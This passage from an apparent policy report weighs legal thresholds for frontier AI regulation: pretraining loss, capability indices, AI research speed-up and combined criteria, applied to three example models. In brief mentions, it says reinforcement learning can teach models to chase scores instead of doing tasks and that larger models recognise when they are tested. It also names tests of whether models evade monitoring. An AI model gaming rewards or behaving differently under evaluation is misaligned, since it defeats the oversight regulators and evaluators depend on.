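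| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Loss and capability also diverged, though less, among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was producing most of the progress. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, as thezvi points out. Loss therefore did not reflect most of the progress in the first period, though it has been informative since, and a regulator could not know in advance which kind of period was coming. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws relied too much on the assumption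 that progress comes from pretraining. Pachocki concedes that the measure leaves out reasoning and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's figures therefore count against a limit on loss alone, which is cruder than Pachocki's proposal.

### Why loss depends on the text

A model's loss depends on the text used to test it. Pachocki's figures measure loss on OpenAI's internal code, and he notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would look misleadingly weak on it because of their training data. A model built for lawyers might do badly on that code and very well on contracts.

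Loss per token also depends on how software cuts the text into tokens. Suppose that two models find a file of a million bytes equally surprising, with a total loss of 250,000. If the first model's software cuts the file into 250,000 tokens, its loss is 1.0. If the second's cuts it into 200,000 longer tokens, its loss is 1.25, although the two predict the file equally well. Dividing by bytes removes the difference:

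250,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.36 bits per byte for both.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested this unit. Microsoft could already report a comparable figure for its own base model, 0.819, but only because it uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and had permission to use OpenAI's test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measured its models on its own data and in its own units.

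Under a legal limit, a developer would want its loss to look high. If the test text were code, the developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it after the loss had been measured. Kaplan makes the general point with Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A government agency could make this harder by keeping its own secret and varied set of texts, but it would also need access to each company's base model before further training.

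Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. It is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.50, and 27% if it is 0.65. Equal changes in a legal limit on loss could therefore allow very unequal gains in ability, and Pachocki expects these changes to matter more as models approach the minimum.

Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining under a limit would do more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed practice problems can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the company's larger recent models do better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is only weak evidence that less pretraining would make models behave worse, because the larger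 models are also better at recognising when they are being tested. Lorica mentions another objection from Anthropic, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

The proposal is still some way from being a legal test. When OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on 30 November, they specified no number, deadline, arbiter or role for government, as Infobae observed.

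### Combined capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index works by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In the simplest form of such a method, the share of a benchmark that a model solves is

share solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply results improve with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves half the tasks. Two models can then have comparable scores even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models link them.

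An index reflects gains from reinforcement learning and better methods, so it ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, while compute and loss do not. Kaplan prefers such measures to loss. But an index becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. Under the formula, raising a benchmark score from 98% to 99% changes the estimated ability about 18 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, few benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview, and reasonable people could choose different ones and get different scores.

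The uncertainty is large enough to matter in court. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range of almost 7 points is about as much as the best score rose between December 2025 and June 2026. A developer whose model came within half a year's progress of the legal threshold could plausibly dispute the result.

The index also measures models against one another. It reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people, as Epoch AI explains, so no particular score means that a model can help build a weapon. An average can also hide a large difference in the one ability a law is about. Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's version of the index, 158.3 to 155.5, even though it was eight times as successful against Firefox. An index is therefore more useful for identifying which developers are at the frontier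 than which models are dangerous.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some people worry more about what a model can do for its developer than for its users. If AI made research much faster, the next dangerous model could arrive before anyone had written rules for the current one. A law could therefore impose duties on a company once AI accelerated its research by a certain factor. Kaplan includes this measure in his alternative to a loss limit, along with outside auditors based at the company, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one.

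One possible measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. It estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, making the company 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if research has to wait for chips.

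METR's estimate of a doubling in Anthropic's progress measures speed more directly, but someone still has to work out the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. The usual explanation is reasoning training. Anthropic's doubling came a year later, and nostalgebraist asks whether it had the same cause. METR had evidence beyond the trend, so its judgement that AI explains most of the speed-up deserves more weight than the trend alone. But a law that used only the trend would have applied to OpenAI in 2024, when the speed-up had a different cause.

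The figures also have to come from inside the company. thezvi notes that the acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic decides what counts as research in its own index. This test therefore needs an outside auditor with full access more than the others do. It also covers few developers, because a small firm that publishes a dangerous model may have done its research entirely by hand.

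### Combining several criteria

The working group that advised Governor Newsom in 2025 sorted possible tests by what they measure: the developer, the cost of making a model, the model's properties, or its effects once people use it. It considered compute the most attractive cost measure but thought it usually worked best combined with other measures. De Mooy takes a similar position and would add checks on later training, on whether the weights are public, and on how widely people use the model.

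The effect of combining tests depends on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that requires a model to meet all three would miss 27% of dangerous models (1 − 0.9^3) and wrongly catch 0.1% of harmless ones. A law that requires only one would miss 0.1% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 27% of harmless ones. Real errors overlap, so the differences between the two laws would be smaller, but in the same direction.

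California and the FRONTIER Act both apply their heaviest duties only to developers that meet every test. This limits the burden, but one failed assumption is enough to exempt a developer from those duties. A broader law that covered developers meeting any one test would be tolerable if it began with light duties, such as notifying the regulator and submitting to a short evaluation. Heavier duties could then depend on the evaluation's result. The regulator would need more staff, and developers would find it harder to predict their duties.

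### Three cases

The table below applies each test to three models. The first took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and is close to the best available. Its developer has trained another model using more than 10^26 operations, and has both revenue and AI spending of more than $10 billion over three years. Many of the 2026 Claude models may fit this description.

The second is an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and is six months behind the leaders at hacking. Its developer has earned $40 million in revenue over three years and has spent $300 million. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a similar kind of model. DeepSeek says it is three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

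The third model belongs to the same large firm as the first. It took 3 × 10^26 operations and is the firm's best model. The firm uses it for research on its successor and never sells it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

| Test | Efficient model, large firm | Open-weight model, small firm | Internal model, large firm |
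|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Company revenue or AI spending, with no compute test | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Firm covered, model missed | Missed | Covered, including decisions about internal use |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered if the firm volunteers and the model is good enough at hacking | Same, but only useful before the weights are public | Firm may ask for a designation, but the 30 days of access precede a release that never comes |
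| Compulsory capability test before release | Covered if testers can draw out its abilities | Covered if the law can reach the firm before publication | Missed |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Probably covered, since better pretraining lowers loss | Uncertain, since loss leaves out reinforcement learning | Covered if the limit applies during development |
| Combined capability index | Covered | Covered only if the line is at least six months behind the leaders | Covered if the firm must score unreleased models |
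| Speed-up of AI research | Covered only through duties on the firm | Missed | Covered if auditors can see internal records |
| Any one of AI spending, hacking ability or research speed-up | Covered | Covered if someone tests it in time | Covered |
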